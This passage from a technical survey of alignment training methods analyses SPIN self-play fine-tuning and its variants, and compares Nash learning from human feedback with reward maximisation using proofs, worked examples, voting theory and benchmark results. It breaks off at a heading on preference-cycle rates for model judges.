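SPIN keeps the formula and changes what goes into it. The demonstration $y$ replaces the preferred response. An answer $y'$ written by the previous version of the model, $\pi_t$, replaces the rejected one, and $\pi_t$ also serves as the reference:

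$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}},\, y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)\right].$$

Nobody compares the two answers. The loss treats the demonstration as better even where the model's own answer is just as good.

The method is derived from a two-player game. The main player learns a score that should be high for demonstrations and low for the opponent's answers. The opponent then looks for the policy with the highest average score, minus a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. This best reply has the same closed form as the optimal policy in RLHF. Chen and colleagues restrict the main player to scores of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$, for which the best reply is $\pi$ itself. Training the main player therefore produces the next opponent, which makes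 the opponent an eliminated player.

### One iteration

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on a set of 200,000 dialogues. They describe the demonstrations as human data, although OpenAI's models wrote these dialogues. The first iteration went as follows:

1. Draw 50,000 prompts and their answers from the dataset.
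2. Have the current model answer each prompt.
3. Pair each of its answers with the demonstration for the same prompt.
4. Freeze a copy of the model as $\pi_t$ and train for two epochs (passes through the pairs) on the SPIN loss.
5. Use the trained model as the opponent and reference in the next iteration.

Later iterations also reused the previous round's pairs, for a total of 100,000. One prompt was about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration named buses and included a disclaimer about having no current data. The starting model produced made-up percentages for each kind of transport, but after one iteration its answer contained no figures and included a disclaimer about lacking recent statistics.

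### Where training stops

Suppose the previous model already matches the demonstrations. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, and swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged. If $z$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards and $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$, the average over both orders is $\frac{1}{2}[\ell(z) + \ell(-z)]$. Because $\ell$ is convex, this is never below $\ell(0)$, which the model gets by staying as it is, so training stops. If the model doesn't match the demonstrations, some other policy has a lower loss. For a fully flexible model, Chen and colleagues derive the exact minimum:

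$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the demonstrations contain answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model starts at 50% for each. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of A rises to 67%, 74% and 77% over three iterations, and approaches 80% with more iterations.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same target. It minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log \pi(y)]$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant, so it is also lowest when the two distributions match. The game therefore does not change the optimum if the model is flexible enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well SPIN can perform.

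However, the formula poorly predicts the path of actual training. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the first three of their four iterations. At that value, exact minimisation would take A from 50% to over 99.999% in one iteration, then shift almost entirely to B in the next. Real runs avoid this because two epochs at a low learning rate stop far short of the minimum.

### How close this is to imitation

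At the first step of each iteration, $\pi$ and $\pi_t$ are identical, and the gradient of the SPIN loss is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}}}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}[\nabla \log \pi(y')]\Big).$$

The second average is zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the model's own answers contribute only sampling noise. The remaining term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning multiplied by $\beta/2$.

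*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) shows the same result for noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model by having it classify samples as real data or noise. If the noise comes from a copy of the model that is updated after every step, the expected gradient is half that of maximum likelihood, the objective of supervised fine-tuning. Updating SPIN's opponent after every step would thus turn SPIN into supervised fine-tuning with noisier gradients.

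SPIN differs because its opponent is a frozen copy of the model that lags behind the one being trained. In the first iteration, the copy stayed frozen for about 1,560 steps. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) explains that noise-contrastive estimation with a fixed noise distribution still estimates the right distribution, but its updates no longer follow the likelihood gradient. In SPIN, as the model moves away from its frozen copy, pairs it can already separate count for less, and the loss lowers the probability of answers the old version favoured. Self-play in board games benefits from an opponent that keeps pace, but in SPIN the second player has an effect beyond noise only because it lags.

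### Against more supervised training

Chen and colleagues scored their models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The starting model averaged 58.14. Another epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered the average to 57.23. SPIN used a quarter of the prompts and raised it to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four iterations. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

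Later runs of SPIN produced much smaller gains. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reran it from Zephyr with 50,000 prompts and ten benchmarks. The benchmark averages for the five iterations were 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62, against 40.65 for two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations. Starting from Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, SPIN never raised the average more than 0.1 above its starting value of 42.51. The researchers were testing a rival method, so they had little reason to tune SPIN carefully.

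The two papers also report different results for the baseline. On GSM8K, further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered Zephyr's score from 26.76 to 25.85 in the original experiments but raised it from 25.85 to 42.25 in the rerun. The starting points may have differed. In their code repository, Chen and colleagues warn that the maintainers of the training library have since changed both the starting model and the configuration. Chen and colleagues also warn that the datasets they first uploaded were incorrect.

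Chen and colleagues found that with extra epochs on the first iteration's pairs, the score levelled off below that of the second iteration. But each new iteration replaces the reference policy as well as the model's answers, and the second also doubled the number of pairs, so the gain can't be credited to the fresh answers alone.

### Falling rewards and two repairs

The SPIN loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the demonstrations and of the model's answers, so it can decrease while both rewards fall. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observed that the demonstrations' reward fell during training, while the reward of the model's answers fell faster. This means the model was becoming less likely to write the answers it was supposed to imitate.

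Their method, SPACE, uses noise-contrastive estimation with the previous model as the noise. With one generated answer per demonstration, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)\right].$$

Each kind of answer now has its own term, so lowering both rewards together no longer helps. The optimum is again the distribution of the demonstrations. Starting from Mistral-7B, which averaged 48.42 on ten benchmarks, SPACE improved at every iteration and reached 52.43 after five. SPIN peaked at 49.33 and ended at 48.57. Generating seven answers per prompt instead of one took over four times as much computing time and made no difference by the third iteration.

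*Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN to address a related problem. In nearly half the samples it examined under SPIN, a higher implicit reward went with a lower probability of being generated. T-SPIN drops the reference policy, so that the loss compares probabilities directly. To steady training, it also adds a third answer from the initial model, a player in the game that never learns. This answer should rank below the current model's. Starting from Zephyr, T-SPIN scored 43.47, against 41.79 without the third answer.

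Dropping the reference policy also changes the target. If the model already matched the demonstrations, a policy that gave every answer the same probability would minimize the main term of the T-SPIN loss, by the symmetry argument above for SPIN. The third answer's term has a weight of only 0.1 and doesn't generally restore the old target. So T-SPIN moves the optimum, but because of the form of its loss.

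The falling rewards explain SPIN's instability better than the cause both teams give, which is that the loss becomes constant once the model's answer equals the demonstration. The rewards fall long before a model can reproduce its demonstrations word for word. The loss is constant for a pair of identical texts, but two answers drawn from the same distribution usually differ, and then the loss still has a clear minimum at the current model.

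### A reward player and a policy player

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, connect SPIN to adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods with applications in robotics. A reward player scores behaviour so as to separate the expert's from the learner's, and a policy player tries to earn a high score:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[h\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}}}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)]\big) - \psi(r)\Big].$$

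The link function $h$ converts the gap in average scores into a payoff, and the regulariser $\psi$ restrains the reward player. Together they determine which statistical distance between the model and the demonstrations the policy player ends up minimising. Li and colleagues give three cases for demonstrations, and extend the scheme to methods that use a preference judge:

| Method | Link function | Regulariser | Distance |
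|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SPIN | $h(t) = t$ | Scores capped at $\pm R$ | Total variation |
| SPIN | $h(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$ | Scores capped at $\pm R$, with $R$ arbitrarily large | KL divergence |
| SPIF | $h(t) = t$ | Average squared score on demonstrations and model answers | Mixed chi-squared |

In linear SPIN, the best reward function gives $+R$ to every answer that is more common among the demonstrations than in the model's output, and $-R$ to every answer that is less common. The resulting gap in expected reward is $2R$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

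For SPIN itself, Li and colleagues use a different proof. They show that Chen's update formula multiplies $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t)$ by at most $1 - 1/\beta$ per iteration if $\beta$ is at least 1. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this same divergence.

SPIF is their own proposal. With $c$ setting the strength of its penalty on squared scores, the best score for an answer is

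$$r^*(y) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y) - \pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y) + \pi(y)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Under SPIN the best score is $\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$ plus a constant, and it grows without limit for demonstrations the model would almost never write. In practice SPIF is a regression. It pushes the implicit reward towards $1/c$ on demonstrations and $-1/c$ on the model's own answers, with a further penalty for large changes.

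For the identity link, $h(t) = t$, Li and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $R^2/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. They assume that the model can represent the demonstrations' distribution exactly and that the allowed scores include the true reward. The result applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers keep the last policy, which may not converge even if the average does. The result also doesn't cover the original SPIN, which uses the logistic link and has no effective cap on scores.

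The experiments used 50,000 demonstrations and five random seeds. Averaged over four benchmarks, with three iterations for each self-play method, the scores were:

| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

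SPIN finished within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models, but on GSM8K it led by 0.6 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.2 with Mistral-7B. SPIF beat both everywhere, though its gains levelled off after the third iteration in a longer, six-iteration run.

The training dynamics differed more than the scores. The size of SPIN's gradient began near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. Widening the score targets from $\pm 0.5$ to $\pm 2$ made SPIF worse, as the theory predicts, but so did shrinking them to $\pm 0.125$.

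### A supply of negative examples?

One objection is that "self-play" in SPIN only supplies negative examples, the answers that training pushes the model away from. The opponent is just the previous round's model, so it is never trained to deceive anyone. A script could do everything SPIN does by periodically regenerating the rejected answers in a DPO dataset and resetting the reference policy each time.

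This describes the algorithm correctly. The negative examples are still a useful part of the data because, unlike a fixed file of bad answers, they contain the current model's mistakes and change as it improves. But the model generates them by sampling, without using any strategy.

The game determines which distance training minimizes, and the distance affects the optimum when the model can't match the demonstrations exactly. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. The first can produce every demonstrated answer but writes nonsense half the time. The second never writes nonsense but can't produce one kind of answer that makes up 1% of the demonstrations. KL divergence is 0.69 for the first and infinite for the second, so supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes it, selects the first. Total variation is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second,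 as does minimizing the mixed chi-squared distance. These last two distances depend on how often the model writes things the demonstrations lack, so training needs samples from the model as well as the demonstrations.

This reply holds for linear SPIN and SPIF. It is weak for the original SPIN, whose distance in Li's table is the one supervised fine-tuning already uses. The convergence theorem also weakens the reply, because it assumes that the model can match the demonstrations, and every distance then has the same optimum. A developer who started with SPIF's regression loss would also train the same model without knowing about the reward player. The experiments don't show whether SPIF's lead over supervised fine-tuning comes from its distance or from its steadier gradients.

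## Nash learning from human feedback compared with reward maximisation

SPIN's game has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning. With comparisons between responses, adding an opponent can change the optimum, because people's preferences need not follow from a score for each response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the score with a trained preference model and looking for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

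### The objective and its equilibrium

Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be its average when one policy writes the first response and another writes the second. Without a KL penalty, the target is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a von Neumann winner, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

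With a KL penalty on both players, the target becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The weight $\beta$, which Munos and colleagues write as $\tau$, has the same role as in RLHF. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. To find the condition it satisfies, hold the opponent at $\pi^*$. The other player then faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward for a response is its win rate against $\pi^*$, and the best reply has the familiar closed form. At equilibrium that best reply is $\pi^*$ itself, so

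$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

RLHF's solution is the same formula with the score $r(y)$ in place of the win rate. The score can be any number, while the win rate must lie between 0 and 1, but this difference has nothing to do with an opponent. The only difference that involves an opponent is that the win rate depends on $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of the win-rate formula.

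### Bradley-Terry preferences without a penalty

When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the highest-scoring response is the best reply to every opponent, so the game framing is decorative in the sense that it doesn't change the optimum. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no ties, Nash learning and reward maximisation both pick this response.

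This depends on the policy being free to choose any response. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. If the policy must produce the first response exactly twice as often as the second, the highest average score comes from a mixture of those two, which averages 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third. But the third response beats that mixture in 50/99 of comparisons, or 50.5%. Average score and win rate are different objectives when a policy can't always give the highest-scoring response, and a KL penalty also prevents it from doing so.

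### Bradley-Terry preferences with a penalty

When two responses differ in score by 4, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, reward maximisation gives the better response a probability of $\sigma(4)$, or 98.2%, while Nash learning gives it only 61.8%.

The opponent does not contribute to this difference. Against an opponent that always gives the worse response, the better response wins 98.2% of the time and the worse one wins 50%. Against an opponent that always gives the better response, those figures are 50% and 1.8%. The better response's advantage is therefore 0.482 against either opponent or any mixture of the two, so its equilibrium probability is $\sigma(0.482)$, or 61.8%.

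The figure is low because the payoff is bounded. The advantage can't exceed 0.5, so at $\beta = 1$ Nash learning gives the better response a probability of at most 62.2%, however bad the other response is. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.12 would bring the Nash policy to 98.2% as well.

Comparing the two methods at the same $\beta$ is therefore misleading. The RLHF policy in this example would beat the Nash policy in 67.5% of comparisons. This is consistent with the guarantee that an equilibrium policy never loses, because the guarantee covers win rates after the KL penalty. The RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.60, compared with 0.03 for the Nash policy.

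With three responses the opponent begins to matter. Let the scores be 0, 2 and 4. Against an opponent that always gives the worst response, the best one wins 98.2% and the middle one 88.1%, an advantage of 0.101. Against an opponent that always gives the best response, they win 50% and 11.9%, an advantage of 0.381. A weak opponent loses to both, so it hardly separates them. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the results are:

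| Training target | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (RLHF) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Nash equilibrium | 43.5% | 31.9% | 24.6% |
| Highest win rate against the fixed reference policy | 43.2% | 32.4% | 24.3% |

The last row has only one learner. Replacing scores with win rates accounts for nearly all the difference between the first two rows, and letting the opponent adapt changes each probability by at most half a percentage point.

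### Preferences that form a cycle

The opponent matters much more when preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people judge responses A, B and C. Each group has one firm preference and otherwise chooses at random. The group sizes depend on a number $\epsilon$, set here to 0.1:

| Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|
| $1/3 - \epsilon$ = 23.3% | B over A |
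| $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ = 38.3% | A over C |
| $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ = 38.3% | C over B |

In the whole population, B beats A 61.7% of the time, A beats C 69.2% and C beats B 69.2%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain every pair equally often, A wins 54% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 46%, so the fitted reward model ranks A first. Without a penalty, RLHF then always produces A, which loses to B in 61.7% of comparisons.

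The Nash policy produces A and B with probability 0.383 each and C with probability 0.233. Each weight is proportional to the margin between the other two responses. All three responses win exactly half the time against this mixture, so no opponent can beat it. The mixture changes gradually with the population. If $\epsilon$ moves from just above zero to just below, the Nash weights barely change, but RLHF switches from always producing A to always producing B.

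Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture reflects the diversity of the population better than a single response does. However, its weights make the policy hard to beat, and they needn't match the share of people who favour each response. B gets 38.3% of the probability although 23.3% of the population favours it, and C gets 23.3% although 38.3% favours it.

Here the second player clearly changes the optimum, so it is not irrelevant, but it can still be eliminated. For a given $\pi$, the opponent's best reply has a closed form, and substituting it leaves one learner with the objective

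$$\max_\pi \; -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{-P(\pi \succ y')/\beta}\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is a soft version of the policy's worst win rate against any single response. Without a penalty, it becomes the exact minimum. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) points out that linear programming can then find the solution for a short list of responses. Language models have too many possible responses for that. When $\beta$ is small, the average inside the logarithm depends mostly on the responses that beat $\pi$ most often, and the reference policy may almost never produce them. Training an opponent is one way to find them.

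### Dependence on the sampling distribution

Munos and colleagues claim that preference models have another advantage, because a reward model depends on which responses were in its training data and a preference model does not. They prove that with unlimited data, a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that generated the data. The response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward.

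In the cyclic example, A ranks first if the three responses are equally common in the data. Suppose half the sampled responses are B and a quarter each are A and C. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the average win rates become 54.8% for C, 49.0% for A and 48.1% for B. The reward model now ranks C first, although people's preferences have not changed. A preference model would learn the same three pairwise probabilities from either dataset.

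The claim has limits. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores, a reward model recovers those scores from any data that cover the responses. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with a finite dataset or an imperfect model, a preference model too is less accurate on the kinds of response that appear less often in its training data.

This benefit requires the game as well as the preference model. A developer could use the preference model without a game, by training one policy to beat a fixed opponent, but the same problem would return because the result would depend on the opponent. The best reply to an opponent that gives all three responses equally often is A, and the best reply to one that gives B half the time is C. These match the reward model's rankings from the two datasets, for the same reason. The unpenalised equilibrium depends on neither the data distribution nor a choice of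 opponent, but adding a penalty makes it depend on the reference policy.

### Measuring the distance from a difference of scores

The worked examples suggest that the opponent matters to the extent that payoffs can't be written as a difference of scores. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. For Nash learning, the payoff is the win rate minus one half, divided by the weight of the penalty:

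$$U(y, y') = \frac{P(y \succ y') - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}.$$

Their measure is the largest error that remains after choosing the best possible scores:

$$\|U\|_\oplus = \inf_f \; \max_{y,\,y'} \; \big| U(y,y') - \big(f(y) - f(y')\big) \big|.$$

The measure is zero exactly when the payoff is a difference of scores. Finding the best scores for a large set of responses is hard, but a simpler quantity bounds the measure. For any three responses, add the payoffs around the triangle, $U(a,b) + U(b,c) + U(c,a)$. This sum is always zero if the payoff is a difference of scores. In general, the measure is at least a third of the sum's largest absolute value over all triples, and at most that value.

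For the three responses scored 0, 2 and 4, with $\beta = 1$, the sum is $0.381 + 0.381 - 0.482 = 0.280$. The best-fitting scores leave an error of 0.093 on every pair, about a fifth of the largest payoff, so they capture most of these preferences. In the cyclic example, the sum is $0.117 + 0.192 + 0.192 = 0.5$ and the error is 0.167, or 87% of the largest payoff, so scores capture very little of the preferences.

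Koriyama and Liang compare three policies. One is the Nash equilibrium. Another comes from their own method, a Markov chain that starts from a response and repeatedly replaces it, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. The third is a reward-maximising policy, $\pi_0$, whose reward $\hat f(y)$ is the average payoff of $y$ against the reference policy. If the measure is zero, all three are identical. As it approaches zero, the Nash and Markov-chain policies agree with each other to first order, and both differ from $\pi_0$ by the same correction:

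$$\pi^*(y) \approx \pi_0(y)\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[U(y,y') - \hat f(y) + \hat f(y')\big]\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the part of the payoff that the scores don't capture, averaged over an opponent who plays $\pi_0$. In the example with scores 0, 2 and 4, $\pi_0$ is the last row of the table (43.2%, 32.4% and 24.3%). The correction changes these to 43.6%, 31.9% and 24.6%, within about 0.1 percentage points of the exact equilibrium.

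The theorem also applies to training that starts from the reference policy and, in each round, computes the best penalised reply to the previous round's policy. When the measure is small, the first round gives $\pi_0$ to first order and the second adds the correction, so further rounds change little. Koriyama and Liang conclude that two rounds may be enough if each one takes a lot of resources.

The result applies to weak or nearly additive payoffs. Because the measure is divided by $\beta$, the result is less reassuring when the penalty is light. At $\beta = 0.1$, the measures in the two examples rise to 0.93 and 1.67, which are no longer small. In the Bradley-Terry example, the equilibrium then gives the best response 97.1%, against 94.4% for $\pi_0$. But a large measure doesn't prove that the targets differ, since both policies in this example approach 100% as $\beta$ falls further.

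The measure also depends on how the designer turns preferences into payoffs. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the win rate, the payoff is exactly the difference between the two responses' scores. The opponent's policy then has no effect on the best response at any $\beta$, so the equilibrium is the RLHF policy.

### Majorities and mixtures

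None of this settles whether the Nash policy is a better target where it differs from the reward-maximising policy. One argument for it comes from voting theory. Liu and colleagues prove that, ignoring ties, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives the same response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner (a response that a majority prefers to each of the others), and that the response it gives is that winner.

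RLHF can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three colours, and Liu and colleagues give one with the same structure. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to all pairs ranks red first. If green, which nobody ranks first, were not an option, blue would come first.

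In voting terms, RLHF follows the Borda rule, which ranks options by their average success in pairwise votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning approximates a different rule, maximal lotteries, which chooses a probability distribution over the options such that no other distribution is preferred to it on average. They favour this rule because it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and because it limits the influence of irrelevant options.

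Red may not be the wrong answer, though. Everyone ranks red first or second, and two of the five rank blue last. If people value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, red is worth 0.7 on average and blue 0.6. The Condorcet criterion depends only on how many people prefer one option to another, not on how much they prefer it.

The other voting argument is that a mixed policy preserves minority views. Liu and colleagues show that if people rank responses at random, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three people, the probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. When there are many responses, the Nash policy is therefore almost always a mixture. The theorem allows some responses to be more popular than others, but only within fixed bounds, and it assumes that each person draws a ranking independently.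 These assumptions fit poorly when a question has one correct answer.

Liu and colleagues also describe cases where the Nash policy fails to preserve diversity. In one example, a response beats its three rivals with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote, and the Nash policy always produces it. In another, four responses form a cycle, and the Nash policy produces three of them with probability one third each. It never produces the fourth, even though the fourth beats one of the others two thirds of the time.

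Liu and colleagues would also like a policy to match people's preferences when these follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that a response preferred by 98.2% of people appears 98.2% of the time. RLHF did this in the example with two responses at $\beta = 1$. Nash learning gave 61.8% there, and would give 100% without a penalty. They leave the design of a game that matches such preferences as an open problem.

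### Average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take strength of preference into account. In their model, each person assigns every response $y$ a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1. Their comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model, so they choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y) - u(y')))$, where $k$ sets how reliably choices follow utility. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

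For Nash learning, the distortion is at most

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}},$$

which is 2.07 for $k = 4$ and 5.0 for $k = 10$. The bound holds for every reference policy and every limit on KL divergence, as long as the comparison is with policies that stay within the same limit.

The proof shows what the opponent contributes. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

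$$\sigma(k(u - v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; k\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(k) - \frac{1}{2}}{k}.$$

Let $u$ be a person's utility for the Nash policy's response, and $v$ their utility for the response of the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including this best policy, even though nobody knows which policy it is. The left side is therefore at least zero on average. Averaging the right side then shows that the best policy's average utility is at most $1/(4\ell) = D(k)$ times the Nash policy's.

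No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. Suppose $k = 4$, and 2% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 98% value the special response at 0 and every other response at about 0.01. Votes then split evenly between any two responses, because a strong preference has only a limited effect on one person's choice. The special response is worth about twice as much on average as any other, but no method can detect this from the comparisons.

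Without a limit on KL divergence, reward maximisation has a distortion of at most $D(k)^2$ and, when $k$ is large, at least about $k$, which is twice the Nash figure. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $k$. The construction that shows this has three responses, and most of the comparisons in the data are between the third response and one of the other two. When $k = 10$, nearly everyone values the first response at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, while 2 people in 10,000 value only the second. Because of that minority, the second response beats the third slightly more often than the first response beats the third, so the second gets a higher reward than the first. If the reference policy almost never produces the third response, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from switching to it, and RLHF chooses the second response over the first, even though the first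 is worth about 500 times as much on average.

That extreme case requires the third response to be more than 20,000 times as common in the comparisons as either of the others, yet almost absent from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues say that the exponential bound relies on such a mismatch, and leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Distortion is also a worst-case measure. In the colour example with evenly spaced utilities, RLHF's choice had the higher average utility.

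### One policy for everyone

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is "intrinsically more pessimistic" than reward maximisation. It trains a policy to do well against the strongest possible opponent, and it isn't clear that a model meant to satisfy users should be trained for that. The distortion bound is a partial answer, since the unknown best policy is one of the possible opponents.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the Nash guarantee on average utility across users is optimal only if every user gets the same distribution over responses, and that it doesn't extend to subgroups. Suppose half of users value only response A and half value only response B. Any fixed mixture of the two has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that can tell the two groups apart gives everyone their favourite and reaches 1.

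Many deployed models have information about their users, such as saved instructions. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that learns one policy conditioned on group membership, where a user can belong to several groups. It applies the central idea of Nash learning within each group, so no fixed distribution over responses should be able to beat the policy by much among that group's members. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training. In the group where each method did worst, distortion averaged 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for theirs.

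## How often preferences form cycles

Nash learning and reward maximisation differ most when preferences form a cycle, so how much the opponent matters in practice depends on how common cycles are. Most measurements are of model judges, the language models that now often compare responses in place of people. Published rates range from under 5% to almost 70%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

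### Cycles and missing winners

A set of responses can contain a cycle and still have a clear best response. In the earlier example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote. The best response is in doubt only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning that every response loses to at least one other.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the preferences must contain a cycle. Every response then loses to some other response, so we can start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the list is finite, we must eventually return to a response we have already visited, which completes a cycle. A cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner, as the example shows.

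The comparison of Nash learning with RLHF drew on work on voting theory by Liu and colleagues, who also prove that any set of responses divides into ranked groups. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and everything in a higher group beats everything in a lower one. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy produces only responses from the top group, so cycles further down don't affect it. Those cycles can still distort a reward model, because its scores depend on every comparison in the data.

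### More responses, more cycles

Suppose three people each rank three responses at random. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so on average 6.7 of those groups would be cyclic.

To see how fast the chance of at least one cycle grows, divide $n$ responses into separate groups of three. Each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the others, so

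$$P(\text{no cycle}) \le \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}.$$

The chance of a cycle is at least 43% with 30 responses and at least 99.7% with 300. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of three or more people, the chance of having no cycle falls at least exponentially as the number of responses grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly, so a long list can contain many cycles and still have a winner.

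Like their result that Condorcet winners become rare, the theorem assumes that people draw strict rankings independently from the same distribution and that responses differ in popularity only within fixed bounds. Each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. A person forms a ranking by picking a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picking the next from those left in the same way, until all are ranked.

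Liu and colleagues' theorem is weaker evidence than it appears for their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Under its assumptions, a randomly chosen person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log \lambda_i$, so the population's preferences contain no cycle. The cycles appear because the panel of people stays the same size while the list of responses grows, which makes the panel too small a sample to judge the list reliably. A preference model trained on many people's choices estimates the population's probabilities, and the theorem gives no reason to expect cycles in those probabilities.

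### Rates for model judges

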